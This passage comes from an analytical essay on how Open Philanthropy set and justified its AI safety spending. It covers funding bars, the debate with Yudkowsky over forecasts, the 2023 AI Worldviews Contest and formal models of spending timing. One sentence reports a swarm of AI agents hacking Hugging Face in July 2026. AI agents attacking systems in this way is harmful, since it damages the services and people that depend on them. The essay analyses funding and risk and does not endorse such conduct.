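The higher bar is enough to explain the drop in AI grants in 2023. If 55% of the previous year's $72 million had qualified, that would have left about $40 million, a little less than Open Philanthropy spent in 2023. This estimate is rough because the 55% also covers biosecurity and community building. Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise in the coming years because so many good projects now needed a funder.

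The procedure didn't require a date for transformative AI or a probability of catastrophe. The team leads may have considered both when they ranked grants, and anyone who expected AI soon would presumably have ranked some AI grants higher. But Karnofsky had decided against estimating the value of each grant, for example by how much it lowered the probability of an existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, and the results had never persuaded him to change his decisions. When a reader asked whether the bar had doubled or tripled, he couldn't say. The health side had roughly doubled its own bar, to about $50 for each extra year of healthy life. Open Philanthropy had no similar figure for AI grants that it could multiply by Carlsmith's 5% or 10%.

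A timeline would most naturally have affected how many years the money had to last. Karnofsky calculated that a funder earning 5% a year after inflation can spend about 8% of its initial capital annually if it wants to run out in 20 years, and about 5.5% if it wants to run out in 50. He considered that difference small. The new bar was stricter than either rate required, since he reported that spending could roughly double before reaching the 20-year pace. That implies annual spending of about 4%, at which the capital would never run out.

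Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, another commenter, asked why Open Philanthropy did not plan to spend its AI money within five or ten years, since many people's timelines had shortened so much. By the same formula, that would have meant spending 13% to 23% a year. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even a median timeline well under 20 years would not obviously justify spending everything that fast. Open Philanthropy might want extra money for a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do. He also thought even a 10% to 25% chance of a later date was some reason to hold money back. He would have supported faster spending if the projects below the bar had been strong enough, but after looking over the ranking, he didn't think they were.

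Karnofsky had considered short timelines, and his reasons for not spending faster justify saving some of the money, but they don't explain why 20 years was the right minimum. He ultimately relied on the quality of the available projects, which Cotra had described in 2020 as the limit on spending.

### The allocation review

While Open Philanthropy could not find enough longtermist projects to fund, it had little need to decide how much of the fortune should go to them. By the autumn of 2022, longtermist fields could absorb more money, and less was available. Berger gave these two reasons for reviewing the split between longtermist work and global health. The decision to hold the review probably came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November.

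When Berger published the conclusions in March 2024, he gave a slightly different account of why Open Philanthropy had revisited its priorities. He now included the surge of interest in AI among the reasons, along with the fall in assets and the loss of the Future Fund. AI seems to have become one of those reasons while the review was under way.

He assessed the surge using the three tests that Open Philanthropy applies to any cause. AI risk now received far more attention, but other philanthropists still gave it little money. Governments had become much more willing to act, with new legislation, international summits and AI safety institutes. The problem also seemed more important to him, because rapid progress had led him to expect AI to change the world more. He added that some colleagues had already considered such breakthroughs highly likely and were less surprised.

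Berger, who had become sole chief executive during the review, attributed his own change of mind to what AI systems could now do. He had spent most of his career on the health side and later admitted that he had started out sceptical of his colleagues' views on AI. In explaining the review, he did not cite Cotra's, Carlsmith's or Davidson's reports, or give a date for transformative AI or a probability of catastrophe. The reports probably still helped to form the views of the colleagues he mentions, and the internal recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz may have used them.

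The review's main conclusion was that Open Philanthropy should roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. Open Philanthropy would keep the higher funding bar it had set after the FTX collapse, so the increase depended on finding enough good projects. On health, it confirmed an earlier decision to cut its support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year, partly because GiveWell had attracted other large donors.

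Berger thought the target was feasible because the number of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, enough to more than double in two years, though there were early signs of a slowdown. Open Philanthropy was therefore planning to grow no faster than the field had recently grown, as one would expect if it based the target on what grantees could absorb. If the field stopped growing, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

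The review also delayed some decisions. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to advertise for someone to run work on lead poisoning, but held off because it didn't know what its budgets would be. The work got its own budget six months later. Berger considered the wider delay on lead poisoning a mistake. He gave no similar example from AI, where a pause had just ended and hiring was already under way.

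### Staff first, grants later

Berger acknowledged that the 2023 expansion of work on catastrophic risks was "more about staffing than funding". Open Philanthropy as a whole had hired 38 people after its previous annual review, and it added more than 30 in the first nine months of 2023. New grantmakers need time to learn the field and find projects, so any effect on grants would come later.

ChatGPT and its competitors had a more direct effect on what the AI team funded. In 2023 the team asked for proposals for better tests of AI agents built on language models and for research on how such models were affecting the world. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that the technical safety team had spent roughly $25 million on tests of agents. That appears to be about half of the roughly $50 million the team committed in 2024.

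In the same review, he said the pace had been too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people, including a failed search for an outside expert to run the technical grants, which Cotra had been managing. He also said, as the earlier explanations had not, that Open Philanthropy had been disappointed by the results of its past spending on technical safety and had been too slow to notice that more capable AI was making such research more useful, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real systems instead of reasoning about them in advance.

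If much technical research had to wait for better models, some of the money that Open Philanthropy didn't spend in 2021 would have achieved little, so earlier forecast dates for AI did not necessarily call for earlier grants. By 2023 good models were available, and delay at that point is harder to defend.

Technical safety grants then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Favaloro's team had published a detailed call for proposals, and the organisation had simplified its approval process so the team could move faster. One recipient, Redwood Research, got $36 million in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That is more than Redwood's three large grants from 2021 to 2023 combined.

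Spending could hardly have more than tripled in a year if good projects had still been as scarce as in 2020. Some of the new projects needed models that hadn't existed in 2023, but others had probably been held up by a shortage of grantmakers. In March 2026 Berger still described grantmakers' time as scarce. He warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, because he was willing to let some of his staff help start organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

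## Whether grant decisions followed the reports

Open Philanthropy's leaders mostly cited practical limits to explain their AI spending and seldom mentioned forecasts. But in December 2025, Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that bad forecasts had controlled the funding, and he invited anyone who knew better to correct him. Karnofsky replied, as did several people who had received Open Philanthropy funding or knew its staff.

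Yudkowsky seems to have been roughly right about what Open Philanthropy believed in 2020, but probably wrong about how much those beliefs determined its grants. Most of the evidence on the second point is people's memories.

### The charge

According to Yudkowsky, Open Philanthropy's thinking before ChatGPT centred on Cotra's median of 30 years and on a probability of AI ruin below 10%, such as Carlsmith's 5%. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with Cotra generally expected AI later than she did. He also recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, got any money would depend on views like these.

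To change his mind, he wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff didn't count, and neither did public statements that AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared these statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats.

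Yudkowsky explained in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies* that he counted only opinions from before ChatGPT because its release changed which opinions lowered people's status. This rule is reasonable for judging whether an organisation was willing to hold an unpopular view, but it excludes most of what Open Philanthropy said and did about AI in 2023.

The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI whose view of risk estimates came up earlier accepted much of the description. The researcher, who had some non-public knowledge of Open Philanthropy's beliefs, wrote in the same discussion that if one had to ascribe beliefs to it in about 2020, they would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a risk of about 10%. But the researcher didn't think that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote these beliefs, or that they had much affected its grants for technical research.

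Karnofsky's comments partly support Yudkowsky on promotion. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky said he had written a series of blog posts on the subject partly because few people saw the world as he and his colleagues did. He thought this was holding them back, and he wanted there to be something people could read. He also described the posts as part of a larger project at Open Philanthropy, whose longtermist team was making very large decisions. He wanted to spread the general picture, which is very different from campaigning for a particular median forecast.

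Yudkowsky had extended his charge to "Oxford EA", meaning effective altruists around the university, and the replies about Oxford damaged his case. In the copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he had run in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Eight participants each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was 17 years after the exercise.

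William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years around that time. He had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Neither man could say what the people who approved the grants believed.

### What the people in charge had put in writing

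Karnofsky oversaw the AI work, so his forecasts matter more than an analyst's. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he pointed to ranges he had published in November 2021, apparently in the post where he defended biological anchors as a soft upper limit. He had given his probability of transformative AI by each of three dates, and said how far someone else's estimate could differ from his before he had trouble understanding their reasoning.

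| By | Karnofsky's probability | What he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 80–90% |

Karnofsky's median was therefore 39 years away, later than Cotra's. That fits Yudkowsky's memory that the leaders leaned towards later dates. By December 2025 Karnofsky put the probability above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier numbers might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he said he knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts looked more correct. He also said Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in one exchange.

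The record on risk estimates is less favourable to Yudkowsky. A participant in the discussion quoted Karnofsky as writing in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". Carlsmith had raised his own estimate above 10% that May. Yudkowsky answered that Karnofsky's idea of a takeover might include some good outcomes. Another participant thought Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic, which is the more natural reading. So Karnofsky, who headed the longtermist portfolio, had publicly rejected risk estimates below 10% at a time when such estimates supposedly determined his grants.

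There is one more document from which to judge what staff believed, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched an essay contest on AI timelines and risk, judged by its own employees. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, published the range of the judges' probabilities:

- For AGI by 2043, they ran from about 10% to about 45%.
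- For an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070, they ran from about 5% to about 50%.

Even after ChatGPT, no judge thought AGI by 2043 more likely than not, so every judge's median was at least 20 years away. Their forecasts were all more cautious than those of Cotra, who had by then put transformative AI at 50% by 2040, and Davidson, whose simulations gave a median of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive work. Definitions explain some of the difference, since the contest's AGI had to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is harder than transforming the economy. The panel also included people from the global health side. Still, if staff had simply taken their dates from the organisation's latest reports, some judges would have put AGI by 2043 at 50% or above.

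The judges' estimates of risk varied more. Carlsmith's original numbers imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if dangerous systems become feasible. At least one judge's estimate was lower, and at least one was about six times as high. Schukraft and Favaloro told entrants that Open Philanthropy's published work on AI "broadly represents the views of the panel", which supports what Yudkowsky remembers hearing from staff. But if that work broadly represents both a 5% and a 50% risk, a grantmaker can't use it to decide which estimate to act on.

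### Acting on the less likely case

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the medians, a grantmaker might have ignored them. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, who evidently knew the staff, wrote that many of them thought grants could achieve the most if AI came early and was dangerous, so they gave extra attention to projects that would help in that case. The commenter's sense was that most of the AI safety money had gone to such projects. The commenter thought the grants would have looked very different if staff had done whatever was best for AI more than 30 years away with a risk below 10%.

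In a made-up example, project A does four units of good if AI arrives within 20 years, and project B does one unit if it arrives later. Each does nothing in the other case.

| Chance of AI within 20 years | Expected good from A | Expected good from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.75 |

A funder who gives the early case 25% has a median more than 20 years away but should still choose A, because the choice depends on the probability of the early case rather than on the median. Below 20%, the funder should choose B. Underestimating that probability by 15 percentage points could therefore have moved money to the wrong project, even if everyone at Open Philanthropy reasoned as the commenter described. How often this happened depends on how much more a grant can do in the early case, which nobody in the discussion tried to estimate.

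The commenter cited as evidence Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was important to how highly he ranked the cause. The statement is good evidence that an early date influenced the strategy. Because it came four years before the first report, it is also some evidence that the reports did not cause the strategy. The commenter believed that something similar was true of the risk estimates but offered no evidence.

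Karnofsky wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should be doing if it had ten, five or three years left, and on whether it was already doing the most important of those things. He had felt that a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He also objected to judging decisions by forecasts. He argued that a trader has to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge the purchase, and may do both well without working out a full probability distribution for its price.

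He thought doing what people with the shortest timelines wanted would often have turned out worse. As he remembered it, many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. Some seemed to want Open Philanthropy to give out as much money as possible. He didn't wish it had done more of that, even if AGI was only a year away.

Karnofsky was defending his own decisions several years later, and he named no grant that came out of the exercise. The grants suggest a longer horizon than three or five years. Open Philanthropy gave fellowships to doctoral students from 2018 and a five-year grant to a Washington think tank in 2019. A student who started a doctorate in 2018 would have been finishing at about the time ChatGPT came out. Spending like this makes sense for someone worried about AI in 10 to 20 years, which fits the 2016 forecast well, but it would have been of little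 use in Karnofsky's three-year case.

Uncertainty about what would reduce AI risk also shaped the grants. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the organisation's AI governance programme. He didn't know whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them, for instance by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He had the same doubt about speeding AI up. A funder with these doubts will tend to pay for research, institutions and training instead of advocacy, whatever its AI forecasts. Berger and Oehlsen say Open Philanthropy did this, and that it gave grantees a lot of freedom for the same reason.

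None of this satisfied Yudkowsky. He argued that papers tend to do more harm than good when a funder pays for them just in case, while telling researchers that AI is probably many years off and probably won't kill everyone. The commenter asked whether the claims about how grants were chosen had then been irrelevant. It seems they had, because Yudkowsky had begun by asking whether certain forecasts controlled the money. He was now arguing that a funder that publicly held those forecasts did harm even when it hedged against being wrong. Evidence about grant decisions can't settle this later claim.

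The most direct way to check whether the forecasts influenced grants would be to count how many of Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups from 2020 to 2023 give a date or a probability as a reason. A high count would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but a low count would be weaker evidence against it, because people leave what they take for granted out of short write-ups. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), the record of the contest prizes, is an example of the format. It gives an amount, a month, a short statement of purpose and a list of recipients. It mentions timelines and risk because the essays were about them, but it gives no forecast.

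The grant records omit some of Open Philanthropy's spending. Jacob Steinhardt said that it had paid for a set of AI forecasts he commissioned, after one participant in the discussion searched the records, found nothing, and concluded that it hadn't. He guessed that the money went directly to Hypermind, the forecasting company, and so never appeared as a grant to him.

### The grants to MIRI

Disagreement over forecasts didn't stop Open Philanthropy from funding MIRI. Yudkowsky rejected both Cotra's median and Carlsmith's probability, and had expected such views to decide his institute's funding. Yet in 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, its largest AI grant of that year, at a time when, by the former grantee's account, its outlook was about 30 years and 10%.

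It isn't quite the evidence he asked for, because funding a dissenter does not give the dissenter any say over other grants. But it is hard to reconcile with the advice he remembers, unless the staff member was wrong or the conversation, which he didn't date, took place later. He also wrote that he hadn't engaged much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause, so MIRI's funding in later years may reflect his choices as well as the funder's.

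Most of the reasons people give for smaller grants to MIRI have nothing to do with dates. One commenter had heard that academics interviewed by Open Philanthropy's staff about funding AI research dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that staff feared associating with MIRI would hurt their own credibility. The same commenter said that, according to the write-up of an earlier grant to MIRI, any amount from $0.5 million to $1.5 million would have been defensible, and staff chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. Both claims are second-hand, and the first is a rumour.

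Karnofsky had had doubts about MIRI since at least 2012, partly because its staff seemed to think they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. Someone who expected AGI within ten years could share this doubt, since it concerns MIRI's judgment.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI was about 15 times its earlier $0.5 million grant. Karnofsky's public forecast for 2036 barely changed between 2016 and 2021, so a change in timelines is a poor explanation for the increase. Something else must have improved Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI, or at least made it more willing to support MIRI publicly.

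### Grantees, outsiders and what staff kept quiet

A funder's beliefs can also affect research without anyone rejecting an application. Researchers may tell a funder what it seems to want to hear, or grants may go to those who already agree with it. Yudkowsky thought both happened but had no estimate of how much each contributed.

Open Philanthropy knew about this problem. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI remembered asking one of its staff for their view on some question. The staff member refused to answer, for fear that grantees would change their views to match the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that people at the centre had strong opinions and wouldn't simply adopt someone else's, but conceded that grantees might have conformed anyway.

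This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory that staff told him exactly which views to address, though different employees may have behaved differently. The contest was inconsistent in the same way, because Schukraft and Favaloro kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't write for any one person's beliefs, but then published the range of the judges' beliefs and said whose work those beliefs resembled.

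Publishing hundreds of pages of forecasts also makes it hard for a funder to keep its opinions from its grantees. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had followed the reports at the time, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had seen them as honest attempts to work things out in public. He found it somewhat awkward that the writers worked for a big funder, but it mattered more to him that somebody was moving the conversation forward in such detail. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but complained that they hadn't seen how hard it is to form beliefs about AI that are unaffected by what pleases one's funders and friends.

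Yudkowsky's main example of grantees pleasing a funder was poorly chosen. He said that one could hire a group of superforecasters and get a 1% probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. (AI systems did reach that standard in 2025.) Someone checked the 2022 forecasting tournament he apparently had in mind and found that the superforecasters had given that outcome at least 5%. Others pointed out that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did, most obviously in their forecasts of spending on training runs, whereas forecasters who wanted to flatter Open Philanthropy would have moved closer to its views. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might secretly have wanted them to disagree in the direction of caution, but he conceded that they might just have been worse than Open Philanthropy at forecasting AI. One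 commenter replied that the opposite story was just as plausible, because a dysfunctional funder might want superforecasters with more extreme views than its own so that it looked moderate beside them.

The former grantee saw more deference among non-grantees. Some communities had adopted Open Philanthropy's views wholesale, which this person attributed more to its reputation for careful thinking than to its money. Yudkowsky's admirers deferred to him in the same way, and both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

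People who deferred to the reports may have missed some of what Open Philanthropy's circle believed. One commenter said that in 2018, about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers said privately that they wanted to take short timelines seriously, but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get into and miss that it was dangerous. If this was common, the published medians were later than some of the private advice, and outsiders were adopting the less urgent view. Another participant wished that people in this position would publish a hash of their beliefs, a short code that reveals nothing at the time but lets them prove later what they had written.

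### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy once offered money to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, whose essay competition ended when FTX collapsed. Schukraft promised a replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022), published on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* set the entry period as 9 March to 31 May 2023.

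Each essay had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that humanity would lose control of it, with catastrophic results. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the other third on how well it clarified the concepts. There were 135 entries for six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners that September:

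| Prize | Authors | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share people's goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can give a starting estimate of the risk |
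| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | Allowing for uncertainty at each step makes a low risk more likely |

Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2022 tournament, recognizing it as the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views. The superforecasters in that tournament had been far less worried about AI than Open Philanthropy's staff. Berger and Oehlsen later mistakenly called this award the contest's top prize.

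So all the money went to work that presented AI as less alarming than the funder thought it was. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the organisation wanted to look open to criticism but rewarded only critics who pushed it further towards the less alarmed view it already favoured. He said the result had been predictable, and that events had since gone the other way.

Schukraft said it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical of the risks, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview. That doesn't fully explain the result, since the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from 10% to 45%, and an essay arguing for 80% would have challenged them just as much. At least one piece of this kind was available, Marius Hobbhahn's argument for shortening Cotra's timelines. A commenter on the results listed it among the work that deserved more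 attention, and it has held up better than the essay on financial markets.

Nobody has reported how many of the 135 entries argued for more alarm and how many for less. Judges with no preference for either side would have given all six prizes to sceptical entries about one time in 64 if the good entries were evenly split, and about a quarter of the time if 80% of them were sceptical. People who already agreed that AI was urgent may have seen little reason to write to a funder that agreed with them. A defender in the 2025 discussion added that Open Philanthropy would never have held the contest if FTX hadn't started one, and that its staff didn't seem excited by the entries.

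Several readers thought the winning essays were weak. Halperin and his co-authors argued that people who expect to be very rich or dead within a few decades have little reason to save, so long-term interest rates should be high if markets expect transformative AI, but rates were not high. Daniel Eth replied that it was obvious without looking at interest rates that markets weren't expecting AGI. Ted Sanders, another entrant, defended the essay because investors have a strong incentive to be right, though he admitted that they had recently mispriced Nvidia. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that Bates had treated forecasters' answers at each stage as independent, an error related to the multiple stage fallacy. Another reader calculated that an ordinary average of the same answers gave a 9.7% risk, well above the essay's headline figure.

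Before any of this, Thorstad, the philosopher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had argued for a panel of mostly outside experts, as is normal for scientific prizes, and at least six months for entrants to do original research. He expected a contest judged by insiders to confirm what they already thought. Schukraft answered that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but the purpose was to update its own thinking, which outsiders couldn't represent. Thorstad's design would have been better for finding out what is true about AI, but insiders were the right judges of what could persuade Open Philanthropy, and that makes the outcome more informative here.

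The winning entries changed the judges' views very little, although the judges had chosen the six from 135 entries largely for their power to change minds. When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy had changed its views, Schukraft replied that even among the judges, he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, complained that the judges hadn't said which of the winning arguments they found useful, so almost nobody would know what to do with the result. Others worried that readers would defer to the choices because of who had made them, despite Schukraft's warning that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion.

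The prizes came to $300,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI that year. In December 2022 it had recommended far more, $6.3 million over three years, for the future work of one set of sceptics, the Forecasting Research Institute. That was nearly as much as MIRI's 2020 grant. Almost all the winners argued that AI was less dangerous or further off than Open Philanthropy believed. Six months later, Berger announced that Open Philanthropy planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks.

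## How much shorter timelines should have changed the spending

A funder in 2022 that expected advanced AI by 2030 or 2035 should have spent faster than one that expected it in 2050. But the most detailed estimate of the right pace suggests that Open Philanthropy was spending too slowly on AI even if advanced AI would not arrive until 2050.

### The best rate of spending

Money that a funder saves earns a return and may buy better projects later, but it can't help prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is spent. To balance these considerations, Open Philanthropy used a rule of thumb. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) set the budget for all causes at 5% of available capital a year, and actual giving was well below that. He thought that if transformative AI came to look imminent, there might be billions of dollars' worth of good opportunities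 to reduce the risk, so he had already allowed for the possibility that a shorter timeline would require a much bigger budget.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replaced the rule of thumb with a formal model. They imagined a single funder in charge of all the money for reducing AI risk. In the simplest version, it spends on research and saves the rest:

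change in money per year = r × M − x

change in research per year = x^0.3

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

M is the funder's money, r is the return on it, and x is the amount spent each year. R is the research accumulated so far, R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and l determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so the funder calculates its chance of success for each possible arrival year, weights each chance by the probability of that year, and chooses the spending plan with the highest total.

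The full version adds influence over the companies and governments that shape AI. Influence fades with a half-life of about three years and gets more expensive as others compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much.

They solved the model for different dates and for different views of how hard it is to make AI safe. These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

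| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A median of 2035 would fall between the top two rows. The timeline matters most when safety is hard. In that case, a funder with decades to go should save until it can afford enough research to make a real difference to its chances, but a funder with eight years to go can't wait that long.

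Cook and Corlouer estimated the capital behind Open Philanthropy in 2021 at about $17.8 billion and assumed that at least a sixth of it, or roughly $3 billion, was for AI. Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI that year, less than 3% of that amount. At medium difficulty, the right budget was about $300 million a year for a median forecast of 2050 and about $900 million for a median of 2030. Halving these figures to allow for the fall in assets during 2022 gives $150 million and $450 million, while Open Philanthropy spent $72 million. Moving the forecast from 2050 to 2030 would have tripled the right budget, but Open Philanthropy was already spending less than half the right amount for a 2050 forecast.

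These numbers depend on rough assumptions. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He assumed that the money would at first grow by 20% a year, partly because of the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks later. Slower growth lowered the best rate of spending, but it remained above the actual rate. In the model, the funder can also buy more research at any time, but Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that real funders lacked large, high-return projects and the capacity to vet them. Even with the model's exponent, raising spending from $80 million to $900 million would only have doubled the research produced that year.

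Cook later reran the model with a range of values for nearly every input. In those runs, the best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, about twice what funders were spending. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards.

Another model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, gives a lower spending rate of about 3% a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades, partly because it includes the value of the good that leftover money could do after AGI arrives. Under this model, a funder in 2022 would have spent at much the same rate whether its median was 2035 or 2050, and Open Philanthropy's pace was about right.

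### An example with two dates

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and can make grants on only two dates, 2022 and 2032. Whatever it saves doubles in between. As in Cook and Corlouer's model, spending x million dollars produces x^0.3 units of research. If AI arrives before 2032, only the 2022 grants help, and otherwise both rounds do. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the expected amount of useful research is

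x^0.3 + (1 − p) × (2(100 − x))^0.3

where x is the amount spent in 2022. Cotra's 2020 model put p at about 10%. Someone who shared Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would have put it at 50% or a little more. The foundation should spend $46 million in 2022 if p is 10% and $67 million if it is 50%. The table also includes a plan to spend $25 million, which is roughly what a funder gets through in ten years at 3% a year.

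| Spent in 2022 | Expected research if p is 10% | Expected research if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 6.67 | 4.87 |
| $46 million | 6.82 | 5.19 |
| $67 million | 6.69 | 5.29 |

A foundation that plans for 10% when it should have believed 50% loses about 2% of its expected research. One that spends only $25 million loses nearly 8%, and it does worse than the $46 million plan under either belief. The forecast matters little here because returns diminish steeply, so it makes sense to spend a good share of the money at each date.

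The example treats every unit of research as equally valuable. In the full model, a small shortfall can matter much more if the chance of success is rising steeply. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used that model to compare timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that went from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changed its plans to match, would raise its chance of success by 35% to 40% in relative terms. Changes in confidence of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and neither did going from 40% to 60% confidence in the short timeline.

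So a wrong forecast does serious harm mainly when the funder is almost sure of it, and Open Philanthropy was not. The largest losses in Cook's results came from the opposite mistake, when safety was hard and the funder was wrongly convinced that AI was close, presumably because it had spent money that it would need later.

### Grants that grow

The two-date example leaves out the best argument that the error mattered, which is that early grants can build organisations that keep growing. In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving uses MATS as an example. The five-person programme that received $250,000 in 2019 had no permanent full-time staff. It now has a few dozen and admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger, who wrote the letter, was choosing from his organisation's successes, and his wife works for MATS.)

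A programme that grows from five trainees to 100 in about six years grows about 4.5-fold every three years. At that pace, one that started three years later would have had only about 22 trainees by the end of the same period. This probably overstates the effect of delay, since a later programme would have started when far more people wanted to work on AI. But training researchers takes time, and spending more later can't fully make up for a late start.

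Redwood Research is a larger example of the same effect. Open Philanthropy began making large grants to it in 2021. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. No funder could have created a group with that experience in the weeks after the attack.

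To add this kind of growth to the example, suppose that research done in 2022 counts double if AI arrives late, because the people it trained are still working. The foundation should then spend $68 million in 2022 if p is 10% and $78 million if p is 50%. With a late date, allowing for growth raises early spending by about as much as switching to the short timeline did without growth. So the compounding argument is mostly a reason to start early whatever the forecast, and it is strongest when there are many years for growth.

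Cook and Corlouer found something similar in a second model, in which the funder has a stock of skills, people, knowledge and trust. The funder can let this stock grow or "crunch", using some of it up on work that helps immediately. With a median forecast of 2040 or 2050, the best plan was to use up no more than about 3% a year at first. With a median of 2030, it was to use up 5% to 10%, which still left most of the effort for growth.

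A funder that expected AI by 2030 would still have had good reason to prefer a short training programme to a five-year doctorate. It might also have looked harder for other student projects like MATS, since 40 grants of that size would have cost only $10 million. But finding 40 such projects would have taken time, and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had little. Open Philanthropy also made the MATS grant before Cotra had finished her draft, when its public forecast was still at least a 10% chance of AI by 2036.

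### Good decisions without good forecasts

Karnofsky's objection to judging decisions by forecasts is partly practical. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that he often tries to put as little effort as he can into predicting something while still making good decisions about it. He prefers actions that work in many plausible situations to "brittle" ones that depend on a particular forecast being right. He already treated a 10% to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 as urgent, and he thought that view was bolder than most people's at the time.

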